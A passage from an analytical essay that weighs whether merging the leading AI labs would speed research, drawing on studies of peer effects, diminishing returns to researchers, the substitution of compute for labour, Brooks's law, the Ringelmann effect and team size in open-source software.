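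Agrawal and colleagues lean towards the view that departments in their study gained recruits at other departments' expense. A merger of the leading labs would leave fewer rivals to recruit from. The merged lab could still attract people from universities, other industries and other countries, which would matter to a government that cares about its national position. But most of the benefit to worldwide research would be offset by losses in the places those people left.

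### When strong colleagues compete

More talent in a field can reduce the output of the people already there. After 1992, many Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States, bringing expertise in areas where Soviet research had developed separately. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran (2012) compared American mathematicians whose research overlapped with Soviet work to those whose research did not. Those in the overlapping areas became less productive. They were more likely to move to a lower-ranked institution or stop publishing, and less likely to write an outstanding paper. The newcomers' work made up for this decline, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the newcomers greatly increased the total amount of mathematics produced.

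The likely reason is that university posts and space in good journals did not grow with the number of mathematicians. Four merging labs would be better off, because each would bring its own chips and budget. But a final training run, like a journal, has room for only so many changes, since each has to work with all the others. If the merged lab trained one flagship model instead of four, four times as many researchers would compete to get their ideas into it, and some good findings would go unused or wait for the next model.

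Borjas and Doran, in *Which Peers Matter?*, used the same upheaval to study the mathematicians who stayed behind when others left the Soviet Union. They distinguished peers who worked on the same ideas, worked in the same place or wrote papers together. They again found strong competition among those working on the same ideas, but also that researchers benefited from collaborating directly with high-quality colleagues.

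This seems to conflict with the evidence from the deaths of star life scientists, where people with the most similar interests lost the most. But that sample included only the stars' coauthors, so Azoulay and colleagues could not tell how a death affected others in the field, and they allowed that a different group might expand to take the star's place. Someone with similar interests can be a partner or a rival, and a merger might turn some rivals into partners. Two experts on the same training method at different labs can't discuss their best results. In a merged lab they could work together, though they might still have reasons not to if they ran competing teams.

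### Working in the same city

*The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021) provides the best case for gathering talented people. Moretti examined how the number of patents American inventors obtained varied with the number of other inventors in the same field and city. In Rochester, New York, the decline of the camera company Kodak roughly halved the local high-tech cluster after 1996. Inventors there who had nothing to do with Kodak or photography became about a fifth less productive relative to inventors in other cities.

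Across all the cities, Moretti found that an inventor in a cluster 10% larger produced about 0.7% more patents. If the same relationship held for much bigger changes, an inventor in a cluster four times the size would produce about 10% more.

The 10% does not directly estimate what a merger would add, because Moretti's clusters are cities, and the inventors in them work for many different companies. Several of the leading American AI labs have their main offices in or near San Francisco, so their researchers may already get much of this benefit when they change jobs or talk to friends at other labs. Merging companies in one city would not enlarge the cluster, although it would remove some of the secrecy within it. Patents are also a rough measure of research, since companies differ in what they choose to patent.

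Top inventors gain from a large local cluster, while German scientists lost nothing when their colleagues disappeared. The difference may be that, besides conversation, a cluster offers specialist suppliers and a wide choice of employers, so an inventor can find a company that needs exactly what they know. A merger would reduce that choice, and might make it harder for researchers to leave a project that has no use for them.

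### Whether a lab can have too many stars

Evidence from finance is less encouraging. As Agrawal and colleagues recount, Groysberg and co-authors found in 2008 that star securities analysts became much less productive after changing firms. Their productivity fell less if they brought teammates with them or joined a firm with better resources. A lab that hires away individual researchers, as Meta did in 2025, runs this risk. A merger can avoid it by keeping existing teams together, but researchers whose teams stay unchanged gain no new collaborators.

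Groysberg, Polzer and Elfenbein (2011), in *Too Many Cooks Spoil the Broth*, studied groups of Wall Street analysts. Groups performed better as the proportion of stars rose, up to a point, after which further stars added less and eventually did slight harm. The pattern was stronger when the stars covered the same few industries, perhaps because they had more to disagree about. Rival AI labs pursue many of the same methods, so their top researchers' expertise is likely to overlap too.

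*The Too-Much-Talent Effect* (Swaab et al., 2014) reported a similar pattern in sport. Football and basketball teams improved as they added top players and then got worse, while baseball teams, whose players depend less on one another, showed no such decline. *Never Too Much* (Gula et al., 2021) re-analysed the basketball evidence and found that extra talent helped less and less, but did not find that it made teams worse. A statistical method that fits an arch-shaped curve can show a decline where the benefit only levels off.

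Even if the harm were real, merging similar labs would not necessarily cause it. If one researcher in ten is a star at each of four labs, the same will be true of the merged lab. The proportion would rise only in a team that the merged lab assembled from its best people. Labs also differ from basketball teams, which share one ball, because they can run many projects at once.

The problem is more serious at the top. Each of the four labs has someone who decides what goes into its next model, and the merged lab needs only one such person for each model. The other three may be excellent researchers who are used to making the final decision. They could accept a smaller role, start a separate project inside the company, or leave.

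### What a lab with strong staff could gain

A researcher can work closely with only a few people at a time. In a lab of 1,000 that already has hundreds of strong researchers, a merger adds many possible partners but gives no one more time to work with them. The benefit comes from better matches, such as two people who had each solved half of the same problem. If the merger let a fifth of the staff work with a top researcher they could not otherwise have worked with, and each became 8% more productive, which is as much as collaborators lose after a star's death, average output would rise by only 1.6%.

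The plausible range for the peer effect is about zero to 10%, and the lower half seems more likely. A 10% gain would require the merged lab to work like a cluster four times as large, and the labs must not already benefit from being near one another. The effect could also be slightly negative if researchers spend more effort competing to get their work into the same model. Better direction by the best 100 people could add more, up to 27% in the taste example, if they could guide 4,000 others.

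Departures could easily wipe out gains of this size. Researchers who leave for a rival can no longer share their work with their former colleagues, so a resignation would cause some of the same loss as a death. If a merger led one top researcher to quit and 47 close colleagues each lost 5% of their output, the lab would lose the work of more than two people on top of the departing researcher's own. New partnerships would take time to make up for that loss.

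## The case that extra researchers add little

Even if nobody resigned after a merger, everyone kept their chips, and the right people found each other, many economists and AI forecasters would expect four times the staff to make much less than four times the progress. People who work at the same time tend to pursue the same ideas, some experiments can't start until others have finished, and researchers can't test their ideas without free chips.

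### The research equation

The usual way to put a number on this goes back to the economist Charles Jones. In the growth models of the early 1990s, an economy that did more research grew permanently faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that this prediction did not fit the record of the industrialised countries, and proposed a modified model. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI and give its common form as

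Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the quality of a lab's methods, measured by how little training compute they need. Ȧ is the amount by which A rises in, say, a month. L is research labour, λ is the returns exponent, and β expresses how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional pace of progress, which is what people have in mind when they say that methods improve threefold a year:

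pace = L^λ ÷ A^β

If λ and β are both 0.5, then once the lab's methods are four times as good, the same staff improve them at half the old pace, because the easier improvements have already been made. The lab needs four times as many people to return to the old pace.

A merger immediately quadruples L but does not change β, because the remaining ideas are as hard to find as before. Apart from the one-off benefit of giving each lab access to the others' files, the immediate change in the pace of research depends only on λ.

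| λ | Pace with four times the staff | Progress per researcher, compared with before | Staff needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.7 times | 44% | 5.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 50% | 4 times |
| 0.7 | 2.6 times | 66% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 4 times | 100% | 2 times |

At λ = 0.5, quadrupling the research staff only doubles output. At λ = 0.4, it raises output by about three quarters.

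### Why researchers step on each other's toes

In *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, Jones and Williams (1999) call this loss the "stepping on toes effect". It can be accidental, as when two people independently discover the same improvement to inkjet printing, or deliberate, as when companies race to patent a more powerful computer chip. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) likewise attributes a λ below 1 to duplicated work in parallel research.

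Extra researchers may also add little for reasons other than duplication. A lab of 1,000 presumably puts its people on the ideas that look best, so the next 3,000 have to work on less promising ones. Some steps must happen in order, and Trammell thinks this limit will matter more as AI agents multiply. Larger organisations also spend more time on communication.

These causes have different implications for a merger. In the earlier example with 100 good projects, one lab completes 25 and four separate labs complete 68 different ones, or 2.7 times as many, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.73. The whole shortfall from four times as many comes from duplication, so a merged lab that avoided it would behave as if λ were 1. A low λ among competing firms is therefore partly an argument for merging them, and applying the same λ to the merged lab would understate its output. But if λ is low because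 good ideas are scarce or experiments have to happen in sequence, a merger won't raise it.

Jones and Williams also estimated how low λ could plausibly be for the American economy. They assumed that the last dollar spent on research returns at least 30 cents a year, and that research takes up at least 2.2% of private business output. If every dollar of research contributed as much as the last one, research would add 0.66 percentage points a year to productivity. Productivity grew by 1.25% a year, and in their model research is responsible for all of that growth. The last dollar therefore contributes about half as much as the average dollar, so λ is about 0.5. They treat this as a lower bound because they chose low values for both the return and the spending.

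An earlier study by Kortum put a similar parameter at about 0.2, but Jones and Williams doubt that the figure applies to their model. Kortum's estimate also came from patent counts, which may be a poor measure of discovery because they showed no clear trend for most of the twentieth century even though research was growing.

The bound of 0.5 is also hard to apply to AI labs. It covers an entire economy of companies that keep secrets from one another and race for patents, so it probably includes much duplicated work that a merger would remove. It also describes what happens when spending on people and equipment rises together, which is closer to a merger that combines chips as well as staff than to a hiring spree.

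### What AI forecasters assume

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* raises coding labour to the power 0.5 by default. Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's analysis of a single Western project, has used 0.4 as his median. He added that "there's really not much evidence pinning this down", and that he thought another researcher, Tamay Besiroglu, saw some evidence for values as low as 0.2. A participant in a separate discussion also used 0.4, but as roughly the harshest penalty they had heard of, and believed it came from studies of software.

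Someone replying to Davidson tested his figure against intuition. At λ = 0.4, 1,000 average researchers achieve as much as one average researcher working 16 times as fast, and at 0.2, only four times as fast. Both seem hard to believe, since a frontier lab does many things that one person could not do even at 16 times normal speed. But 0.4 also implies that 1,000 researchers achieve as much as 100 working 2.5 times as fast, which the same person found fairly reasonable. Their median estimate of λ for changes of a likely size was about 0.55, which would make a lab with four times the staff 2.1 times as fast.

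If both intuitions are sound, λ varies with group size. It would be high for a tiny group, where each new member brings a missing skill, and lower for a lab that already has specialists in everything. For a merger, the relevant λ is the one for growth from about 1,000 people to about 4,000, which is closer to the second case.

The exchange ended with doubt about whether the two people had been estimating the same quantity. One was estimating how much less many people achieve working in parallel than a few people working faster. The other's figure might also have included the effect of scarce compute. The same ambiguity affects most quoted values of λ. The AI Futures Project's model applies the penalty to coding labour before chips enter the calculation, while Jones and Williams's equation applies it to people and equipment together, so the two figures of 0.5 agree only by coincidence.

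### Why past growth cannot settle the question

Comparing how fast research staffs grew with how fast technology improved can't isolate λ, because the rate of improvement also depends on β. When a growing staff makes steady progress, either the extra people added little (a low λ) or ideas became much harder to find (a high β), and the totals look the same in both cases.

Jones and Williams had to assume a value for λ before they could calculate how much harder ideas had become to find. In one of their calibrations, a λ of 0.25 goes with a β of about 0.14, 0.5 with 0.27, and 1 with 0.54. Each pair fits the same American growth record equally well.

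Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If λ is 1, ideas had become 18 times harder to find. If λ is 0.5, they had become only about 4.2 times harder to find, because the extra researchers had raised research effort only that much. Both values fit the data on chip density and researcher numbers.

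The data on AI are newer and less reliable, but have the same limitation. Cunningham and colleagues take both research effort and the quality of methods to be tripling every year. The pace of progress stays steady only if L^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so λ must equal β, but the data don't determine the value they share. Even the equality is uncertain, because another estimate they cite has methods improving tenfold a year, which would make λ about twice β. The method also assumes that progress has been steady, and it explains a lab's improvement without counting the academics and rivals whose ideas the lab used.

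For a merger, the choice between these pairs affects how soon the benefit arrives more than how large it eventually becomes. Suppose λ equals β, research effort triples every year, and a merger also multiplies one lab's effort by four. The lab's methods improve faster at first, but this makes new ideas harder to find sooner, so the pace gradually returns to what it would have been without the merger. Whatever the value of λ, the methods eventually become four times as good as they would otherwise have been, a lead of about 15 months at the usual rate of improvement. After the first year, though, they would be 3 times as good as without the merger if λ is 1, 2 times if it is 0.5, and 1.8 times if it is 0.4.

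That calculation favors the merger, because it requires the merged lab to keep tripling a research effort that is already four times as large and leaves out what the original lab would have learned from its rivals. Still, it shows that a merger can eventually bring a large benefit even if λ is low. It also shows that λ matters most to people who care about the next year or two, including many who want a national project in order to win a race.

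Separating λ from β requires a sudden change in research labour, so that the pace of research responds before ideas become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs could give their teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, but a lab would then have to leave some promising projects short of people on purpose. Varying the amount of AI labour instead would be easier. The easiest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

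The answer about doubling both bears most directly on a merger. A manager who expects 41% more progress from twice the staff and twice the compute is implicitly assuming a λ of 0.5, and one who expects 62% more is assuming 0.7. Managers might overstate the benefit to get a bigger budget, and few have seen their resources double without much else changing. But even a rough survey would be better than the guesses forecasters use now.

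Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents one well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. This would show when additional agents start to repeat each other's work. The test would be much easier to repeat with agents than with people. However, copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, so they may duplicate each other's work more than a human staff would.

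### Larger groups and larger grants

Studies of ordinary science can compare many research groups at once, without having to know how quickly ideas become harder to find. Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (*Research groups*, 2015) gathered data on 398 heads of life science groups in the United Kingdom. Larger groups published more papers, but a group twice the size published less than twice as many. Citations and journal impact factors also rose with group size, but only very weakly.

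Cook and colleagues concluded that a funder would get more research from many small groups than from a few large ones, unless a postdoctoral researcher or doctoral student cost less than 20% as much as a group leader. This implies that a leader contributes about as much as five other members, though some of that gap may arise because the leader's name appears on everything the group publishes. But if leaders matter this much, adding juniors to an existing group is a poor guide to the effects of a merger, because four merging labs bring their group leaders with them. On this evidence, a merger that kept the same groups under the same leaders would not lose anything.

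Grants show a similar pattern. *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues, 2016) compared the funding of 12,720 researchers in Quebec from 1998 to 2012 with their publications from 2000 to 2013. As a researcher's funding rose, each extra dollar generally added fewer papers and less scientific impact. The researchers with the most funding did not stand out on either measure.

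Neither study assigned people or money at random. If committees give the largest grants to the most able researchers, as they try to, then the true benefit of extra money is even smaller than it looks. But large grants may pay for expensive work that produces fewer, more useful papers, and citations would only partly measure that usefulness. Research at a frontier lab resembles this expensive work. Some questions take a large team and thousands of chips to answer, and ten small groups with a tenth of the chips each might make less than a tenth of the progress.

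These results support a λ below 1 more strongly than they support any particular value. They also concern concentration on one person, who has limited time to supervise people and spend money. A merger puts many such people under one owner, and it causes this kind of loss only if the owner then enlarges the groups or gives most of the chips to a few researchers.

### When experiments wait for chips

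A lab has enough chips for 100 experiments a month, and each of its 100 researchers proposes one. If it hires 300 more people and buys no chips, it still runs 100 experiments. The newcomers can still help the lab pick the best 100 of 400 proposals, check the code more carefully, and design smaller experiments that answer the same question. How much they add depends on how far this work can replace running experiments.

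Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily people can replace chips in research. At σ = 0, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, so an extra researcher without extra chips adds nothing, like an extra driver without a lorry. When σ is between 0 and 1, extra people help, but by less and less as chips run short. When σ is above 1, a lab can make up for a shortage of chips fairly well with more people.

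In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from what labs chose to buy. They used 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024. For each lab and year, they compared the ratio of research compute to staff with the ratio of wages to the price of compute. If labs spend a larger share of their budget on chips when chips get cheaper, compute and staff are substitutes.

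The paper's baseline estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, was 2.58, which makes the two good substitutes. The paper then argued that an experiment is informative only if it is reasonably large compared with the best current models, and counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that research needs researchers and near-frontier experiments in fixed proportions, so extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

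The two calculations use the same spending records but conflict because they price compute differently. A unit of computing power became much cheaper relative to a researcher's wages, and labs moved their spending towards compute, as buyers do when one input can replace the other. But frontier models grew so quickly that a single near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. By the second measure, labs spent a growing share of their money on the input whose price was rising, as buyers do when they can't manage without it.

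It isn't clear which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had better data for the baseline. But if the baseline were correct, allowing for the size of frontier models should not have changed the answer, and doing so changed it completely. The truth may be in between, because researchers can learn some things from models of any size.

The data are too weak to support a firm conclusion in either case. Labs don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of the compute used for training, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI that year, in which 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would do little harm if the true ratio never changed. But the number of near-frontier experiments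 a lab can run is its research compute divided by its training compute, so assuming a fixed ratio means assuming that this number never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. Both also helped to write the later paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which describes the findings as inconclusive.

### How forecasters combine people and chips

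The AI Futures Project's model takes a middle position. According to a reader's summary of its equations, the number of experiments a lab completes is

X = (α × C^ρ + (1 − α) × S^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where C is research compute raised to the power 0.65, S is coding labour raised to the power 0.5, and α is the weight on compute. The median estimate of ρ is −0.155. Since σ = 1/(1 − ρ), this corresponds to a σ of 0.87, so people and chips are only slightly worse at replacing each other than in the standard textbook case, where σ is 1. Coding labour itself combines people and AI agents across many different tasks, with a ρ of −2. This means that a surplus of labour on one coding task does little to make up for a shortage on another.

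Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses the textbook case, in which research effort is labour raised to the power α multiplied by compute raised to the power 1 − α, and notes that this is an important assumption. The whole product is then raised to the power λ. If α, the weight on labour, is one third and λ is 0.5, the exponent on extra staff without extra chips is only one sixth.

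A weight of about one third for researchers is defensible. In these models, a lab that spends sensibly devotes a share of its budget to each input equal to that input's weight, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is around a third of the cost of developing models. The table uses that weight throughout. It applies a λ of 0.5 to research effort as a whole, except in the second row, which uses the AI Futures Project's separate exponents for labour and compute.

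| How well people can replace chips | Pace with four times the staff and the same chips | Pace with four times the staff and four times the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (σ = 0) | 1 | 2 |
| Slightly less than the textbook case (σ = 0.87) | 1.25 | 2.3 |
| Textbook case (σ = 1) | 1.26 | 2 |
| Well (σ = 2.58) | 1.35 | 2 |

Economists disagree about how well people can replace chips (σ), but this matters little for a merger that combines the labs' chips as well as their staff. Whether the chips are included makes more difference than the value of σ. Even across the widest range of values for σ, quadrupling the staff on the same chips raises the pace of research by at most about a third, while quadrupling both at least doubles it.

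Some researchers think that people matter more than a weight of one third implies. Forethought reports that *AI 2027* surveyed AI researchers, who expected their progress to be 40% slower with a tenth of the compute. If that pattern holds for smaller changes, researchers with a quarter of the chips each would be about 26% slower, so four times as many would do 2.9 times as much work before any allowance for stepping on toes. With a λ of 0.5, the pace would rise 1.7 times on the same chips, well above anything in the table's middle column.

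Budgets may understate the value of people, because labs can't always hire as many as they want. One reader of Whitfill and Wu's work guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its output by 1.5, and doubling its chips by only 1.18, even though the company spends more on chips. Together, the two guesses imply 1.77 times the output from doubling both, or a λ of about 0.8. The reader thought the main burden of new staff might be the time managers spend training them, which wage bills don't include. If so, a merger has an advantage over hiring, because the new colleagues are already trained. However, the interviewed researchers were imagining a shortage they had not experienced, and could easily have underestimated how often they would be waiting in a queue.

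The forecasters are very unsure how tightly chips limit research. In the AI Futures Project's model, unlimited coding labour would make research 2 to 201 times faster (90% range).

### What a merger brings besides people

Much of this pessimism concerns adding researchers and nothing else. A supporter of merging can reply that the other three labs also bring group leaders, working code, trained teams and their own chips. Their staff are productive on the day they join, and the merged lab doesn't have to find 3,000 new people of the same quality. For a merger, the last column of the table is more relevant than the middle one.

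The reply is convincing about chips as long as the merged lab keeps using them for experiments. But Whitfill and Wu's second calculation suggests that building a larger flagship model could cancel the gain in near-frontier experiments. If four labs each have enough chips for ten such experiments a year, the merged lab has enough for forty. If it then builds a flagship model four times as large as before, each near-frontier experiment needs four times as much compute, and the lab can again run only ten, with four times the staff. The damage is limited if small experiments are a good guide to large models. If they are not, most of the additional researchers would have little to do.

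The reply is weaker when λ is low because of a scarcity of good ideas. Teams that bring their own chips still draw on the same stock of promising directions. The chips let them reach the less promising ideas sooner but don't make those ideas better. The stock is not completely fixed, though, because new chips can open up directions that were too expensive before.

More important, the merger adds no researchers to the field as a whole, so the field's L does not change. A low λ therefore gives no reason to expect the field to slow down. It implies only that a lab four times the size of each of its predecessors is ahead of them by less than a factor of four.

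For a merger in which staff keep their compute, λ plausibly lies between 0.4 and 0.7, and 0.5 is a reasonable middle value. Jones and Williams's lower bound and most forecasters' guesses fall in that range. A higher value is more likely if much of the usual loss comes from rivals secretly doing the same work, since the merged lab can stop that. A value near 0.4 is more likely if the labs are already short of good ideas, or if most experiments have to wait for earlier ones. A value of 0.2 would mean that quadrupling both staff and chips made research only 32% faster, which is hard to reconcile with how much the labs pay for both.

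## The case that coordination costs cancel the gain

Even if the merged lab keeps everyone's chips and has plenty of good ideas to test, its staff must agree on what to do, keep one another informed and fit their work together. The coordination cost, c, is only what they lose this way beyond what the separate labs already lost. In the example with 100 good projects, a c of 32% would reduce the merged lab to the 68 different projects that four separate labs complete. For the merged lab to have no more findings to use than one of the separate labs, c would have to reach 45 to 62%, depending on the spillover share.

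### Brooks's law

The best-known warning about large teams comes from Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's Operating System/360 in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975), he concluded that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", though he called this an outrageous oversimplification. It concerns only people who join a project that is already behind schedule, but people often quote it as a law about large teams.

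Brooks gave three reasons why adding people may not speed up a project. Newcomers need training, which takes time from the people already doing the work. If every part of the job affects every other part, each person also has to coordinate with everyone else. A team of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so doubling a team from three to six raises the number of pairs from three to 15. Finally, some tasks can't be divided. Adding women can't shorten a nine-month pregnancy, and Brooks thought much debugging was similar, because one fault has to be fixed before the next comes to light.

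In Brooks's worked example, three people have a job that should take four months, but the first month's work takes them two. If the rest of the estimate is right, nine person-months of work remain and the deadline is two months away, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them while the other two carry on. That leaves seven person-months of work for five trained people, who would finish about 4.4 months after the start, later than planned but sooner than the five months the original three would have needed. But Brooks concluded that the newcomers would save no time, because the team must also redivide the work among five people, discard some of what it has done, and test for longer.

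The result depends on the deadline. A month of training is ruinous when two months remain, but much less serious for a lab with years of research ahead. But the extra pairs of people who need to coordinate remain for as long as the team stays that size.

### Counting the pairs

A simple model puts the second and third of Brooks's reasons into one equation. If one person would need a time of 1 to do a job, n people need

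time = 1 − p(n−1)/n + k × n(n−1)/2

Here p is the share of the work that people can do in parallel, and k is the time that each pair's communication adds, as a fraction of the time one person would need for the whole job. If people can divide the whole job (p = 1) and k is 0.001, each pair adds one day to a job that would take one person 1,000 days.

| Arrangement | Pairs that communicate | Time (one person = 1) | Output lost to communication |
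|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 10 | 0.21 | 5% |
| 10 people | 45 | 0.145 | 31% |
| 20 people in one group | 190 | 0.24 | 79% |
| 20 people in four teams of five, where only the leads talk across teams | 46 | 0.096 | 48% |

A single group of twenty takes longer to finish the job than a group of five, and the best size for a group of this kind is ten. But splitting the twenty into four teams of five cuts the number of pairs who must coordinate from 190 to 46, with ten pairs in each team and six among the four team leads. The four teams then finish the job in less than half the time one team of five would take.

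The calculation for four teams assumes the work divides cleanly, so that none of the other 144 pairs needs to talk. If 49 of them do, the twenty people take as long as ten people in a single group, and if 114 do, they take as long as five. Dividing people into teams also doesn't speed up work that has to happen in order. If a tenth of the job can't be divided (p = 0.9), the four teams need 0.19 of the time one person would take, twice as long as when the whole job can be divided.

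Much of a frontier lab's work can probably be divided among separate teams. Two teams testing different ideas on small models have little to discuss until they have results. The final training run needs more coordination because all the changes have to work together. A merger would add few pairs of people who need to coordinate if the teams kept to their own experiments, but many if all four staffs worked on one flagship model.

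The model also overstates the time lost to coordination, because it assumes that everyone else stops work during each conversation. Twenty people can hold ten conversations at once, so they could cover all 190 pairs in 19 rounds. The single group of twenty would then finish in 0.07, and the best size would be about 32 people instead of ten. Nobody has measured k at an AI lab, so the model can show how coordination might cancel the gain from a merger, but not whether it would.

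Real projects do form teams, which reduces the number of pairs of people who have to coordinate. Capiluppi and Adams, in *Reassessing Brooks' Law for the Free Software Community*, followed ten years of work on KDE, a free desktop system. They counted two developers as linked if both had worked on the same file, and the link was stronger the more files they shared. While KDE had between 50 and 230 developers, the average link was about half as strong as when there were around ten. Capiluppi and Adams credit good management and regular division into teams. Once KDE passed 250 developers, however, the links were at times six times as strong as in the early days, most likely because some people contributed to several teams at once. The study leaves out email and chat and doesn't measure how much the developers got done, but the late rise suggests that a large project can't rely on its teams staying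 separate.

### Pulling on a rope

Psychologists call a similar pattern the Ringelmann effect, in which each person achieves less as the group grows. Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, measured how well men pushed and pulled loads in the 1880s. In *Ringelmann rediscovered*, Kravitz and Martin (1986) tracked down his original article and found that comparing groups with individuals was only a secondary aim. His results became famous through a later summary, and Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974) quote it in *The Ringelmann Effect*. Two people pulled at 93% of their individual strength, three at 85% and eight at 49%, so eight people pulled about as hard as four should have. Ringelmann mainly blamed poor coordination.

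Ingham and colleagues repeated the experiment with 17 groups of six students, who pulled on a rope attached to a gauge. The loss was smaller and soon levelled off. Pairs pulled at 91% of their individual strength, groups of three at 82% and groups of six at 78%. The differences between groups of three and larger groups were not statistically significant.

A second experiment removed the need for coordination. Thirty-six blindfolded students each pulled alone, while assistants behind them swayed the rope and grunted to give the impression of helping. Students pulled at 85% of their full strength when they believed they were in a group of three, and at 86% when they believed they were in a group of six. Most of the loss in the first experiment therefore seems to have come from people making less effort when they thought others were pulling too. For groups of six, poor coordination would explain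 about eight of the 22 percentage points lost.

Pulling a rope takes no planning or discussion, so these experiments are weak evidence about research. They suggest that effort may fall when nobody can tell who contributed what. But nearly all of the drop occurred by the time a group had three people, and a lab of 1,000 is already far past that size.

### Open-source software

Open-source software projects offer better evidence, because they keep a public record of every change and who made it. Researchers using these records have reached opposite conclusions.

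*How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?* (Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi, 2014) examined 164 projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors. It compared the number of active contributors with the number of changes they submitted in each five-day period. Output typically rose with the number of contributors to the power 4/3, so doubling the group multiplied output by about 2.5. If that held for a merger, four times the staff would produce more than six times as much.

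Sornette and colleagues offered two explanations. Contributors may prompt one another to do more, for instance when one person's change reveals a fault that another fixes. Alternatively, a few people may do most of the work, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. If the second explanation is right, a merger would bring no advantage, because the four labs already employ their most prolific people. A simpler possibility is that an approaching release brings out more contributors and makes each of them busier, even if they do nothing to help one another.

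Ingo Scholtes and two co-authors found the reverse in 2016. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016), a reply to their study, describes the findings. The study covered 58 popular projects, all with more than 50 developers, and counted anyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days as a team member. Output per active developer fell as teams grew, at a rate that implies a loss of 28 to 39% when a team quadruples. Output per team member fell by 65 to 70%, but many of those members had contributed only once. Team size explained little of the variation between periods. There was a sign that coordination was responsible, since productivity fell fastest in projects where developers had to build on the changes of more and more colleagues as the team grew.

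Maillart and Sornette replied that the two studies had mostly looked at projects of different sizes. Most of their own projects had fewer than 50 contributors, and in their data too, the advantage of size disappeared once more than 30 to 50 people were active.

*Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) tried to settle the matter with a more balanced sample. A random sample from GitHub, the website that hosts most of this work, contains almost no large teams, because 95,763 suitable projects have two to four members and only 28 have more than 871. The researchers therefore chose 201 projects spread across ten size bands and measured output in eight ways, from the number of changes to the complexity of the code. On every measure, people in larger teams produced less, with output per person falling by 22 to 30% each time team size doubled.

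That figure compares teams whose members edit the code of the same number of colleagues, and edit other people's code equally often. In practice, developers have more contact with each other as a small team grows, and those with more contact tend to be more productive. Gote and colleagues think this is why studies of mostly small projects can find a benefit from size that actually comes from contact. A merger would change both size and contact, so their results without adjusting for contact may be more relevant. Those results imply a loss of 13 to 21% each time a team doubles, or 24 to 38% for a team four times the size.

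They also found that productivity was lower in teams whose members spent more of their time changing someone else's code. An earlier paper, *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (Gote, Scholtes and Schweitzer, 2019), found the same for individual developers. In a merged lab with one shared codebase, nearly everyone would start out working mostly on other people's code.

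The choice of projects explains only part of the disagreement. In *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, Gut and Goldman (2024) applied each team's method to the other's projects. Sornette and colleagues' method made 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects appear to benefit from larger teams. Scholtes's method made 130 of the 159 recoverable projects from the other study appear to suffer from them.

Gut and Goldman found a flaw in each study. Sornette and colleagues had apparently kept only the periods in which team size and output were clearly related, which left out many in which extra people made little difference. Scholtes's method included each project's first months, when one or two founders often upload a large amount of code they have already written, which makes tiny teams look extraordinarily productive. The original studies differed by 99 percentage points in the share of projects that benefited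 from larger teams. Correcting both flaws and using all the projects reduced the gap to 49 points, and nobody has explained the rest.

These results depend so much on method that neither exponent is very reliable. But only large teams matter for a merger of labs, and the researchers disagree less about those. Scholtes and Gote found productivity losses in large teams, while Maillart and Sornette claimed little or no advantage above about 50 people.

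### Software written by companies

Volunteers choose their own tasks and can leave whenever they like, so commercial projects may be a closer match for an AI lab. But there is less good evidence on commercial projects. Gut and Goldman describe a study by Lavazza and co-authors, who discarded more than half of a large industry dataset because of its poor quality. In most cases, the remaining data showed neither a clear benefit nor a clear penalty from scale.

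QSM, which sells tools for estimating and tracking software projects, compared projects that used large teams with the average in its own database. Large teams saved some time on small projects, but the saving disappeared at around 100,000 lines of code, though they did not take notably longer on bigger projects. They also produced more defects, and their projects cost three times the average for a system of 50,000 lines and almost eight times the average for a system of one million.

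If the extra people caused those differences, most of their work was wasted. But managers may give large teams to projects that are unusually hard or already in trouble, and QSM's customers pay it to help them avoid overstaffing. The comparison also doesn't test Brooks's law, since it doesn't separate teams that started large from those that grew late.

### Whether the law only describes bad management

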